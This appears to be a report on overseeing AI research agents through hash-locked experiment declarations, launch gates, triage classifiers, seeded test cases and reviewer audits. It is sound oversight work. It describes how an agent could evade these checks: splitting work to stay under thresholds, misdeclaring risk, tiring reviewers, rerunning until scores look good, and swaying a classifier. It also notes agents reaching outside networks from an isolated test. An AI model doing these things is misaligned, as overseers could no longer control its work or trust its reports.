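- **Computing time:** the software adds up the maximum GPU-hours in every declaration for the project.
- **Capability:** it compares the forecast for the new model with the score of the model the project started from. In the example above, the second experiment would already be forecast to reach 6 points above the start, and a person would review it.
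- **Risk category:** an experiment that uses an earlier model or dataset inherits that experiment's category if it is higher than its own.

The computing total has to grow when the agent files a declaration, not when the runs finish. Otherwise the agent could file forty declarations in the same minute, and each would pass because the total was still zero. Even then, a warning can come late. If forty declarations are for 12.8 GPU-hours each, the first thirty-nine add up to 499.2, so the total crosses the 500-hour threshold only with the fortieth, when most of the work might already be finished. A laboratory can avoid this by asking at the start for an estimate of the whole project's GPU-hours and having a person review it if it is above the threshold.

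The agent shouldn't simply add forecast gains together, because two changes that each help by 3 points may help by only 4 when combined. It should test the current model at regular intervals and base its next forecast on the measured score, so that the comparison with the start of the project relies on results rather than a series of forecasts.

Totals also create a problem for long projects. Once a project has crossed a threshold, every later experiment, however minor, would go to a person. A reviewer who has looked at the whole project should therefore be able to reset the totals to zero. The agent must not be able to reset them itself, or to open a new project, which would have the same effect.

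A person should decide where one project ends and another begins, but agents on different teams may still share models and data. If an experiment starts from a model that another project trained, the software should measure capability gain from the start of that earlier project.

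## Fixing the declaration before launch and recording changes

Project totals and inherited risk categories work only if agents can't change a declaration after filing it or run anything without one. A laboratory can lock each declaration's text at filing and use a launch gate to block any run that has no declaration.

### From draft to running job

Software can take the curriculum declaration from draft to launch in six steps:

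1. It checks that every field is present and specific, so it would reject "several runs" and ask for a number.
2. It writes the declaration in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and a fixed format for numbers and dates.
3. It computes a hash of that text.
4. It stores the text, the hash and the time in a log that the agent can't edit. The time comes from the log's own clock.
5. It attaches the declaration's identifier to each job that the agent submits.
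6. The launch gate looks up the identifier, recomputes the hash and compares the job with the declared limits. If anything doesn't match, the job doesn't start.

A declaration's hash is the same kind of fingerprint as a dataset's. With the widely used SHA-256, the hash is a string of 64 characters, and changing "512 GPU-hours" to "513 GPU-hours" produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash, so an agent can't swap in a better prediction later without someone noticing. The standard form is necessary because even an extra space would change the hash.

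Anyone who controls the log could still replace a declaration and its hash together. To expose this, each entry can include the previous entry's hash. Altering a declaration then breaks the chain from that point on, and anyone who kept a recent hash can detect the change.

The gate must also launch the same code it checked. If a job runs from a folder the agent can edit, the agent can change the code after the check. In *The Fly That Stopped*, a study of software that tests websites for security flaws, Moutesidis (2026) avoided this by either running live experiments from a separate copy of the code or banning changes until the experiments finished.

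### What a hash can't prove

If the log's clock is reliable, a hash proves that this text existed at that time and that nobody has changed it since. The text may still be false. The agent may also have run the experiment already, or filed rival declarations with different predictions. A launch gate and a count of all filings close some of these gaps:

| Gap | Launch gate | Count of all filings |
|---|---|---|
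| False text | Blocks a job that exceeds the declared limits, but can't check the purpose or forecast | No help |
| Earlier runs | Ties every run on the platform to a declaration, but misses runs elsewhere | Shows earlier declarations on the same question |
| Rival declarations | No help, since each one is valid | Shows how many there are |

An agent might run experiments that don't pass through the gate, such as training a tiny model in its own workspace or sending test questions to another company's model. The laboratory has to route this work through the gate too, or accept that the log is incomplete.

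Counting declarations is also difficult because an agent can describe one question in several ways. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that public registries already deal with rival filings. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. A laboratory could match declarations by model, dataset and test instead of wording, and count them across all the agents on a project.

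### Using the count to judge results

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built a research prototype that uses such a count and governs agents that analyse brain scans. A language model turns a question, such as whether people with Alzheimer's disease have a smaller hippocampus, into a machine-readable plan that specifies the measure, the expected direction, the groups of patients, the number of tests and the criteria for success. Software checks the plan's format, then hashes and locks it before reading any outcome data. Fixed scripts run the analysis, and fixed rules determine whether the agent may report the result.

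Under one of these rules, CONFIRM corrects for multiple tests using the largest of three numbers: the tests the agent declared, the tests in its log and the tests it ran. If an agent declares one test but its log contains forty (illustrative figures), CONFIRM corrects for forty, so the agent gains nothing by declaring too few. If the search history is unknown, the claim fails.

Wei and colleagues tested CONFIRM on 150 claims they had deliberately spoiled, for instance by taking most patients from one scanning site and most healthy people from another. CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of them, and none at its strictest setting. Four other methods, including language models acting as judges, accepted 23–38%. The strictest setting also rejected 59% of the claims that published research supports, although 87% of those failed to replicate in a second group of people.

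These figures don't show how much freezing contributed, because every method judged the same frozen plans. Most of the advantage came from a check for differences in sites and scanners. Without it, the strictest setting would have accepted another 24% of the spoiled claims, whereas removing the correction for multiple tests made no difference. Wei and colleagues also designed the spoiled claims to break rules that CONFIRM checks.

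### A runner that enforces the protocol

In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026), the program that ran the experiment would not start unless the protocol matched, byte for byte, the version committed to the code repository. The study tested whether a second language model, the critic, could improve the software tests that a first model had written. Otterson planted small bugs in the code and counted how many the tests caught.

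*Relic* (2026), which tests AI agents on software tasks, has a similar check. Its batch runner requires hashes of the evaluation environment and the qualification plan, and a check before launch compares the stored test results with the frozen workload.

Otterson's first experiment had 15 cells, one for each combination of five programs and three methods. Otterson attempted one cell five times. Otterson discarded the original run because of a measurement fault, and three reruns then failed. Before the last attempt, Otterson wrote in a deviations log that another failure would count as missing data. That attempt also failed, so the cell stayed empty. The protocol had ten numbered amendments, plus one to a prompt template. The first experiment cost at least $11.05, of which $4.23 paid for runs that counted.

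These precautions didn't prevent a false result. The first analysis found that a critic from a different company was better than one from the same company, with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. An adversarial review of the finished analysis then found that a limit of 16,000 tokens per reply had silently cut off the wordier model, and the software had rejected its unfinished tests. After Otterson fixed the fault and reran the affected cells where possible, the p-value was 0.0625. Otterson points out that publishing the original result would have broken no procedure, because the test was preregistered and the runs were real.

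Before the second experiment, Otterson set rules for reruns. A crashed run got one rerun and counted as missing if that failed too, and nobody could repeat a valid run to get a better score. One run timed out, then finished on its second attempt. Replies hit the new limit of 32,000 tokens three times, but this time the software detected and recorded it.

### People at the points of commitment

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(HUMAN) ATTENTION IS (STILL) ALL YOU NEED*, present HLER, a prototype in which AI agents carry out social science studies on large population datasets and people make the decisions that fix the plan. A person chooses the research question before seeing any estimates, approves the method before seeing the final estimates, and decides whether to publish. The paper describes this as preregistration built into the system's architecture.

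Out of 100 HLER runs, 16% had a critical failure, compared with 72% of 100 runs that used the same language model without the gates. But HLER also used fixed code to prepare the data and compute the estimates, while the model wrote that code in the comparison runs. A smaller experiment with 20 runs per condition separated the two changes:

| Failure rate | With human gates | Without human gates |
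|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

With fixed code, the gates made a difference of three runs in 20, which could easily be chance. Zhu, Wang and Zhang also counted failures in a way that favours HLER. They treated a person's refusal to approve a flawed study as successful containment, but the comparison version had nobody who could refuse. Even with the gates, 35% of runs lacked a credible method for showing cause and effect. The experiment used only Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nobody measured how long people spent at each gate, so a laboratory can't use the experiment to estimate the delay.

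### Preregistering for the next language model

A hash can't show that an agent hadn't already tried the experiment in private. For studies that use language models as measuring instruments, Thomas and colleagues propose to solve this by committing to a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers adjust their prompts and settings on current models, then register the full procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the final analysis on the first eligible model that a company releases afterwards.

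Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day they judged to have fewer calories. The second day was the correct answer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as producing a false result if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

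The false result did not carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment. Seven combinations had produced a false result on the last model before they registered, and six of those results did not carry over to the next model, Grok 4.20. In a simulation where the researcher picked the most promising combination, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of false results.

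The diary figures are less impressive than they look, because random guessing would produce similar ones. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. The next model, also guessing at random, would fail to repeat 69% of these flukes, which is close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues report. The protocol may have filtered out mostly noise on this task. That is useful, but it is weaker evidence of how the protocol handles deliberately tuned prompts.

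Committing to a single combination protects against false results, and waiting for a newer model would not be enough without that commitment. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one combination, so a researcher free to search again could have found such a combination.

The median wait for the next eligible model would have been 10.3 days, which is tolerable for an important finding but far too long for an agent that completes 12 runs an hour. For routine experiments, the platform could choose the random seeds and a sample of hidden test problems after it stamps the declaration. This would add only seconds, and the agent would face conditions it couldn't have tried beforehand. It offers less protection than waiting for a new model, because the agent could still have practised on similar problems.

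### Amendments before and after results

An amendment should be a new log entry that leaves the original declaration unchanged and includes the original's hash, the exact change, the reason and the approver's name. The platform should add a list of the runs that had finished and the results the agent had opened by then, so that readers don't have to take the agent's word that the change was made before seeing the results.

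An agent should be free to correct its plan before any results exist. The amended declaration goes through the same validation and risk rules as a new one, and any human approval applies only to the hash the person approved. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a small model and then change the entry to a frontier one.

Some changes become necessary when runs have finished but nobody has looked at the results. Moutesidis had planned a comparison on ten websites, but two of them repeatedly jammed the testing software. The study dropped both under a checklist written in advance, and a reviewer signed the change before anyone inspected the results. (The reviewer was a separate AI-assisted session under Moutesidis's direction, so the signature offers limited independence.)

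After the amendment, the frozen analysis program still required ten websites and returned "incomplete". According to the written record, nobody had computed a p-value, yet the preserved output contains one. Moutesidis reports the conflict and leaves both records unchanged, which is the right policy for a laboratory's log. Anyone who amends a declaration should also update any program that depends on the changed field.

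An agent shouldn't be able to amend the prediction, measure or analysis for a set of runs after it has seen their results. It can still report an analysis it thought of later, if it clearly labels the analysis as such. For example, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a study of AI agents' reliability with more than 30,000 scored trials, discloses that some parts ended with fewer trials than planned and that it tested one hypothesis with a statistic chosen after the results came in.

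To act on what it has learnt, the agent should file a new declaration linked to the first. CONFIRM, for example, keeps the original claim's failed verdict and adds every revision to the number of tests. In one case, the software rejected a claim that older people have larger ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain) because the analysis hadn't accounted for which version of a program processed each scan. The model proposed three revisions. The software rejected one that restricted the study to people aged 65 or older, because that subgroup wasn't on the permitted list. The other two passed, first on the original data and then on data the search hadn't used.

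When a model tried to fix 215 rejected claims, it produced 70 revisions that passed every check on the original data, but only 17% of those tested on fresh data passed again. Agents should therefore have to confirm a revised idea with new runs, even if they have declared every attempt.

### Urgent fixes

Anyone, including the agent, should be able to stop a run without filing anything first. A change that only tightens the limits, such as closing a network port, can take effect immediately if the log records it automatically. A person should approve any change that loosens a limit before it takes effect, however urgent it seems, and the run should be paused until they do.

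Moutesidis describes an experiment in which a command-line tool updated itself partway through and caused a series of failures. A rule written in advance halted the work after three failures. The reviewer agreed to discard the affected runs, and the experiment resumed with automatic updates off.

An agent that finds a bug halfway through an experiment has to decide whether the earlier runs still count. Suppose the curriculum agent discovers after 20 runs that the program loading its data skips some examples. It should record the old and new code versions and decide what to do with the 20 runs before it looks at their scores. If it has already seen the scores, a person or a fixed rule should decide, because the agent could keep the runs that support its prediction and discard the rest, citing the bug.

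### Delay and control of the log

Validation, hashing and the gate's check should take seconds, so most of the delay will come from people. With a standing declaration, an agent running an overnight search doesn't have to file before every five-minute run. An outage is more disruptive, because the gate has to block new jobs while it can't reach the log. Runs already under way can continue, and a named person could issue a pass that lets new jobs start and expires within hours.

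The log's keeper should be independent of the people and agents whose work it records. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* relies on timestamps in its own code repository, which it acknowledges is weaker than registration with an outside body. Dates in such a repository normally come from the user's computer, whose clock can be wrong. Otterson pushed the protocol to a public repository before the second experiment, so outsiders could have copied it immediately. But 21 sets of starting tests also had to be fixed before the runs that used them, and Otterson published one of these only with the final results.

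Inside a laboratory, a security or infrastructure team could run the log, with no research team able to edit it. Agents may also maintain the platform's code, so people should review every change to the log or the gate.

The laboratory could send an outside auditor one hash of the whole log each day to guard against tampering by the laboratory itself. The auditor would learn nothing about the experiments but could later confirm that a declaration was in the log on a given date. If the laboratory wants to publish the hash of a single declaration, it should add a long random number to the text before hashing it. Declarations are short and follow a template, so an outsider could otherwise guess likely versions and hash each one until one matched.

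## Deciding which experiments people review

Declarations probably help a laboratory choose which experiments people should review, if the software that sorts the experiments also examines their code, settings and permissions. This is a judgement, because nobody seems to have published a test of how much a declaration adds to those other sources. A laboratory that kept its declarations and run records could do the test itself.

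### A day with 10,000 declarations

Three measures describe how well software performs triage, or sorting declarations by how much review they need. Recall is the share of risky experiments that the software flags for human review. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless experiments that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged experiments that needed human review.

Suppose agents file 10,000 declarations in a day, and 20 of the experiments need a person. With 90% recall, the software flags 18 of the 20. A false-positive rate of 2% sounds low, but it means about 200 of the 9,980 harmless experiments. If each review takes 15 minutes, the day looks like this (all figures are illustrative):

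| | 2% false positives | 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Risky experiments flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Harmless experiments flagged | 200 | 50 |
| Total for people to read | 218 | 68 |
| Precision | 8% | 26% |
| Reviewers' time | 54 hours | 17 hours |

The reviews in the first column would take about seven full-time reviewers, and those in the second about two. Reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms. Raising recall to 100% would add only two reviews, or half an hour of work.

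Classifiers have reached comparable error rates on a different task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that decides whether the company's coding agent may take an action, such as running a command. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. It blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage then reasons about the actions the first one blocked. Together, the two stages blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. If the same rates applied to the illustrative day, people would spend 217 hours reviewing 867 declarations with the first stage alone. With both stages, they would spend 14 hours reviewing 57 declarations, but the software would miss three or four of the 20 risky experiments.

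The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The miss rate also depends on the test cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the same system on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate, partly because the agent could edit files without the classifier checking the edits. Triage would similarly miss runs that bypass the launch gate.

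People may also disagree about which 20 experiments are the risky ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by coding agents. One reviewer called 87 of them safe and another only 45. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but a laboratory should have several people label the cases it uses to measure recall.

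### When agents declare the wrong category

Suppose agents declare 30% of the risky experiments as low risk, whether by mistake or on purpose. If the software uses that field alone to decide which experiments can start immediately, six of the 20 risky experiments skip the classifier. The classifier flags 90% of the other 14, or 12.6 on average, so recall falls from 90% to 63%. Even a perfect classifier would catch only those 14, for a recall of 70%.

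Reviewers would not notice the problem from their daily work, because they would have only slightly fewer experiments to read and the false-positive rate would stay about the same.

The software should therefore also use the code, the settings and the permissions. If these let it catch half of the six misdeclared experiments, recall would recover to 78%. The launch gate can check which checkpoint and dataset a job will load, how many GPUs it can use and whether it can reach the internet, whatever the agent wrote in the form. The agent also writes the code, but the code has to do what the experiment requires. Even an honest declaration can differ from what will run. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), the worst of three agents had plan and execution diverge in a third of cases.

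A laboratory's ordinary code review may not cover research code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory where an AI reviewer screens code changes and people act on its output instead of reviewing every change independently. The AI reviewer mostly handles infrastructure and code close to production. It covers research code less consistently because the screening takes place in the main codebase, and researchers don't always merge their code there. Declarations mostly concern research code, so the scan should happen at the launch gate.

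### What the declaration adds

Once the software can read the settings and permissions, the only parts of the declaration that add much to triage are the experiment's purpose and its expected capability effect.

An agent might train a small model to predict which inputs will crash a program. The code would look much the same whether the aim was to fix bugs before a release or to find ones that an attacker could exploit, but a reviewer would want to know which. Similarly, the settings show that an agent will train a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens, but not whether it expects a gain of 3 points or 20. A second model could forecast the gain from the code, though it may not have access to the earlier result that gave the agent its idea.

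The agent writes both fields itself, and its account can mislead a classifier as well as inform it. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which hides the agent's explanations from its classifier to keep the agent from talking it into a bad decision. The classifier sees only the user's requests and the agent's actions. When the developers added the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier missed more dangerous actions. It missed the fewest when it saw only the actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

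Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and they concern single actions, not experiments. Still, they suggest that a person's statement of purpose helps a classifier more than an agent's does. A laboratory could attach the researcher's original request to each declaration and show it to the classifier separately from the agent's text. As with the risk category, the agent's text could then make review stricter but never lighter. But reviewers would have to handle some false alarms that an honest explanation from the agent could otherwise have prevented.

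To find out how much declarations add, a laboratory could sort the same past experiments in three ways:

- from the code, settings and permissions alone
- from the declaration alone
- from both together

Each method would rank the experiments from most to least worrying, and reviewers would work down each list for the same number of hours. The best method is the one that leads them to the largest number of risky experiments. Equal time matters because declarations take time to read. In 17 hours, a reviewer can get through 68 experiments at 15 minutes each, but only 51 if reading the declaration as well raises that to 20 minutes. A clear statement of purpose could also shorten the review, since the reviewer wouldn't have to work out the purpose from the code.

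In this test, people other than the reviewers should decide which experiments were risky, with access to everything, including the results. Each list needs its own reviewers, because anyone who reviewed two lists would recognise experiments they had already seen. The declarations must be the ones filed before launch, because one written afterwards could reflect what happened. The test probably needs a hundred or more risky experiments, since with only 20, a difference of one or two between lists could easily be chance.

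Past declarations may also look more useful than future ones will be. If nobody used them to choose which experiments people reviewed, the agents had nothing to gain from a misleading description. The laboratory should add some risky experiments with false declarations and report those results separately.

Suppose a laboratory uses code, settings and permissions to choose which experiments people review, and this selects 85 of 100 risky ones. If adding the declaration raises the number to 95, the laboratory should keep asking for purpose and expected effect and should check the answers carefully. If the number rises only to 86, those fields add little to triage, although they may still be useful for honest statistics or later investigation.

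### Measuring recall with seeded cases

People read every flagged experiment, so they can easily measure the false-positive rate by counting the harmless ones. Recall is much harder to measure because nobody reads the experiments that the software lets through. On the illustrative day, two of the 9,782 unflagged experiments are risky, and a random check of 100 would have only about a 2% chance of finding either one.

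Staff reports offer another way to check whether a monitor misses problems. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months and says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but this comparison can't detect problems that both missed. Out of tens of millions of records of agents' work, about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, or roughly seven a day, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

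A seeded case is an invented risky experiment that testers file among the real ones. Because the testers know which cases are seeded, they can count how many the software misses. If they file 60 and the software flags 54, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 95%. At that rate, the software would miss between one and four of the risky experiments on a day with 20.

Sixty cases are too few to compare the software's recall across six hazards. With ten cases per hazard, if the software catches nine of the ten cybersecurity cases, its true recall on cybersecurity could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

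Each seeded case needs a full declaration and working code. Some declarations should give a false purpose or a category that is too low, and other cases should split one risky project into several harmless-looking filings. The people who build the classifier shouldn't see the cases in advance, and the launch gate must refuse to run them even if a reviewer approves them.

Seeded cases can also test the reviewers. If the software flags 90% of them and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the whole system catches 72%, so a laboratory that published only the 90% figure would overstate its safety.

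Testers can only seed hazards they have thought of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related experiment in which an AI system is told to subvert the research process and tries to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate evaluations. The laboratory measures the share of these attempts that its oversight catches. An AI attacker might find routes that human testers would miss. But the experiment needs a sealed-off copy of the laboratory's real workflow, which is expensive to build and never entirely realistic. As Chan and colleagues note, it also can't show whether an AI system would attempt any of this without being told to.

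### Tired reviewers

People can miss most seeded cases. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

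This is the company's own study, and it supports a product change the company wanted to make. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. They were also answering quick requests in the middle of other work, which is harder than spending 15 minutes on one declaration. Anthropic found that its users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they do seem to read them. A declaration is more like a plan than a permission request, which gives some reason to hope that people will read declarations too.

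Reviewers also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of AI agents' code on open-source projects through 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last. The median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues, not more careful reading.

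The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their code would be sensible. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and don't claim to have established the cause. They point out that approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Fading attention seems more likely than well-earned trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose comments declined most.

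If attention does fade, flagging more experiments can make a laboratory less safe. Turan models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. Suppose one person has to skim the whole list on the illustrative day, and their reliability starts to fall after 25 reviews. They would recognise about 7 of the 18 risky experiments if the list had 218 experiments on it, but about 13 if it had 68. The software has the same recall in both cases, and only the number of false alarms differs. Turan assumed the shape of this decline and didn't measure it in people, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

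An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In Turan's simulation of a guard that sends most routine actions to a person, a malicious request that followed 50 harmless ones got past the tired reviewer 40% of the time. An agent that files many borderline declarations before a dangerous one could unintentionally tire the reviewer in the same way. A daily limit on flagged declarations per reviewer would help, as long as experiments over the limit wait for another reviewer instead of starting automatically.

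Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their own approval rates have changed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that whoever oversees the work shouldn't benefit from approving it. A researcher waiting for an experiment's results should therefore not approve it. The paper also proposes tracking whether reviewers disagree with agents less often over time. A falling rate is ambiguous on its own, but seeded cases can help explain it. If reviewers reject fewer real experiments and still catch the seeded ones, the agents have probably improved.

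Boilerplate could make the problem worse, because an agent can fill thousands of declarations with the same polished sentences. There seems to be no direct evidence on how this affects reviewers. A laboratory could test it by putting the same hazard in two declarations, one in plain wording and one among standard phrases, and showing them to different reviewers. In the meantime, the review screen could put the fields that differ from the project's last approved declaration at the top. Software should identify the differences, because an agent summarising its own changes might leave out the important one.

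Checks before filing can also save reviewers from reading vague declarations. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a research prototype for OpenAI's Codex that prompts the agent to examine its plan before carrying it out. The agent checks whether the plan specifies the objective, the evaluation criteria, the permitted changes and the conditions for accepting the result. Because the agent assesses its own plan, this check can improve careless plans but doesn't protect against misleading ones.

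### Is oversight keeping up?

A laboratory can outgrow a good triage process within a month. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. More automation could widen this gap by producing more experiments and leaving fewer people who understand them, but it could also narrow it, because agents leave detailed logs and can help with checking.

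They propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Besides the sabotage experiment, these five are the most relevant to reviewing experiments:

| Metric | What the company records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped choices such as launching a training run, and who oversaw it | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including reviewing AI output | Time isn't the same as attention, and tracking raises privacy concerns |
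| Defects after review | Faults in AI-generated work, by the kind of review it had | People disagree about what counts as a defect, and some never come to light |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | AI systems may evade detection |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval | Someone has to collect the rules from every team and keep them current |

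Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with the metrics on high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and permission lists, because these take the least work. Defects take the most work to measure, but declarations could help most directly with this metric. If the register shows how each experiment was sorted and who read it, the laboratory can later compare defects in experiments that started immediately with defects in those a person approved.

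That comparison could mislead, because people read the riskier experiments, which might have more defects even when the review is good. The laboratory could make a fairer comparison by randomly choosing which experiments near the bottom of the medium category a person reads.

Outsiders may also want some of these figures. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers disclose what proportion of changes to their frontier training pipelines a human expert reviews, and how. A high proportion would offer little assurance if the experts approved nearly everything by habit, so developers should also report the share of seeded cases that those experts catch.

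### Testing whether people understand the work

A reviewer can approve an experiment without understanding it, and these metrics might not show it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) also object that Chan's metrics have no threshold at which a laboratory must act. In October 2026 they proposed auditing how well people understand the work, instead of auditing the work itself.

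An independent auditor, ideally from outside the company, selects a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training recipe. After studying it, the auditor calls in the people responsible at short notice and questions them for up to about 90 minutes, as in a doctoral defence. They may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Together, they must show that they thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and that they know the results reasonably well. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably.

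The auditor grades the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory pauses development of the contribution and any release that depends on it until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the responsible unit can lose its authority to release anything. Individuals face no penalty, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

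A small number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 45 audits have a 90% chance. A laboratory can therefore use this method to learn that its staff have lost track of their agents' work in general, but the method is unlikely to find the one dangerous experiment that nobody understood, so the laboratory still needs triage for that.

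Bodkin and colleagues support their case with data on code changes in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use, compared with the rate before such signs appeared. They fell by 54% for changes without those signs, so AI authorship may not be the whole explanation, although some AI use surely went undetected. The median regular contributor also submitted 183% more code, so reviewers had to spread their attention more thinly. The number of comments is only a rough measure of understanding, and open-source projects may differ from frontier laboratories.

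No laboratory has tried the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules need refinement. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may also be reluctant to fail it. The proposal includes an independent board to oversee the auditors, but few organisations currently have the expertise to do the audits.

Declarations could make the audits easier, because auditors need evidence of what people understood when they approved the work, not what they learnt just before the audit meeting. A declaration has a date and names a responsible researcher, but if the agent wrote all of it, the declaration doesn't show that the researcher understood any of it. For experiments that a person reviews, the form could ask the responsible researcher to write two sentences without AI help, saying what the experiment is for and what result would make them stop it.

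## Checking the declaration against platform records

After an experiment runs, software can compare most of its declaration with the platform record, without relying on the agent's own report. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating coding agents in research, includes the same principle in its evaluation rules: "candidate self-reports do not certify compliance." The comparison shows how much ran, and on which model and data, but not why the agent ran it.

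### Eight fields that software can compare

The tolerances below are illustrative and not any laboratory's practice. A container is a packaged copy of the software a job uses, such as its libraries.

| Field | Platform record | Comparison | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Scheduler's log of GPUs reserved, and for how long | Total for all jobs under the declaration, against the declared maximum | 2%, for starting and stopping jobs |
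| Number of runs | Scheduler's list of jobs | Every launch, including failures, against the declared number | None, except labelled restarts |
| Code version | Hash of the files copied at launch | Same hash as the declared version | None |
| Container | Hash of the container | Same hash as the declared container | None |
| Model weights | Hash of the checkpoint the job loaded | Same hash as the declared checkpoint | None |
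| Datasets read | Storage log of files opened | Every file is on the declared list | None for extra files; unread files don't count |
| Network connections | Firewall log, including blocked attempts | Every destination is on the declared list | None, except the platform's own services |
| Start time | Scheduler's clock | First job starts after the filing time | A few seconds, for differences between clocks |

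The hash comparisons work only if the declaration contains the hashes. A container's name isn't enough, because a name like "latest" can refer to different software from one week to the next. The curriculum declaration omits the container and the code version, so the platform can only check whether later runs used the same ones as the first.

The scheduler counts GPU-hours for every GPU a job reserves, whether or not that GPU does any work. This is the right number for a budget, but it can overstate how much training took place. The storage log misses training examples that the agent writes into its code or generates during the run.

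A laboratory could also compare the finished model's size with the declared size. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can invent better machine-learning methods, limits model size because agents could otherwise raise their scores by submitting a bigger model. *MLS-Bench* also found that agents with permission to edit more of the code often made changes unrelated to the task, and did worse as a result. An undeclared change to the code is therefore worth checking but is weak evidence of bad intent.

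Network logs are needed even when an experiment is supposed to have no network access. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents reached outside systems from a test that was supposed to be isolated, so the actual network access differed from what was declared.

### 96 runs instead of 40

The curriculum agent declared 40 runs and 512 GPU-hours. Suppose the platform metered 96 runs and 1,340 GPU-hours (all figures in this example are illustrative). The launch gate allowed the overrun because it checked each job separately. If it had kept a running total, it would have stopped the experiment at 512 GPU-hours.

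The excess is 56 runs and 828 GPU-hours. Several things could explain it:

| Explanation | Kind | What the platform record would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs crashed and the agent restarted them | Innocent | Short jobs with error codes, each followed by a job with the same settings |
| The agent wanted more reliable averages | Innocent | New random seeds for both orders equally, with every score in the report |
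| A slow disk or faulty GPU prolonged the runs | Innocent | The usual number of training steps, with the GPUs often idle |
| Another experiment used the wrong identifier | Innocent | A different dataset or checkpoint, and another declaration with runs missing |
| The agent repeated runs until the score looked good | Troubling | New seeds for one order only, launched after the agent had seen earlier scores |
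| The agent tried undeclared settings | Troubling | Settings that differ in more than the order of the examples |
| The agent trained its favoured order for longer | Troubling | More tokens read in each run |
| The agent did other work under this declaration | Troubling | Code, data or saved models unrelated to the question |

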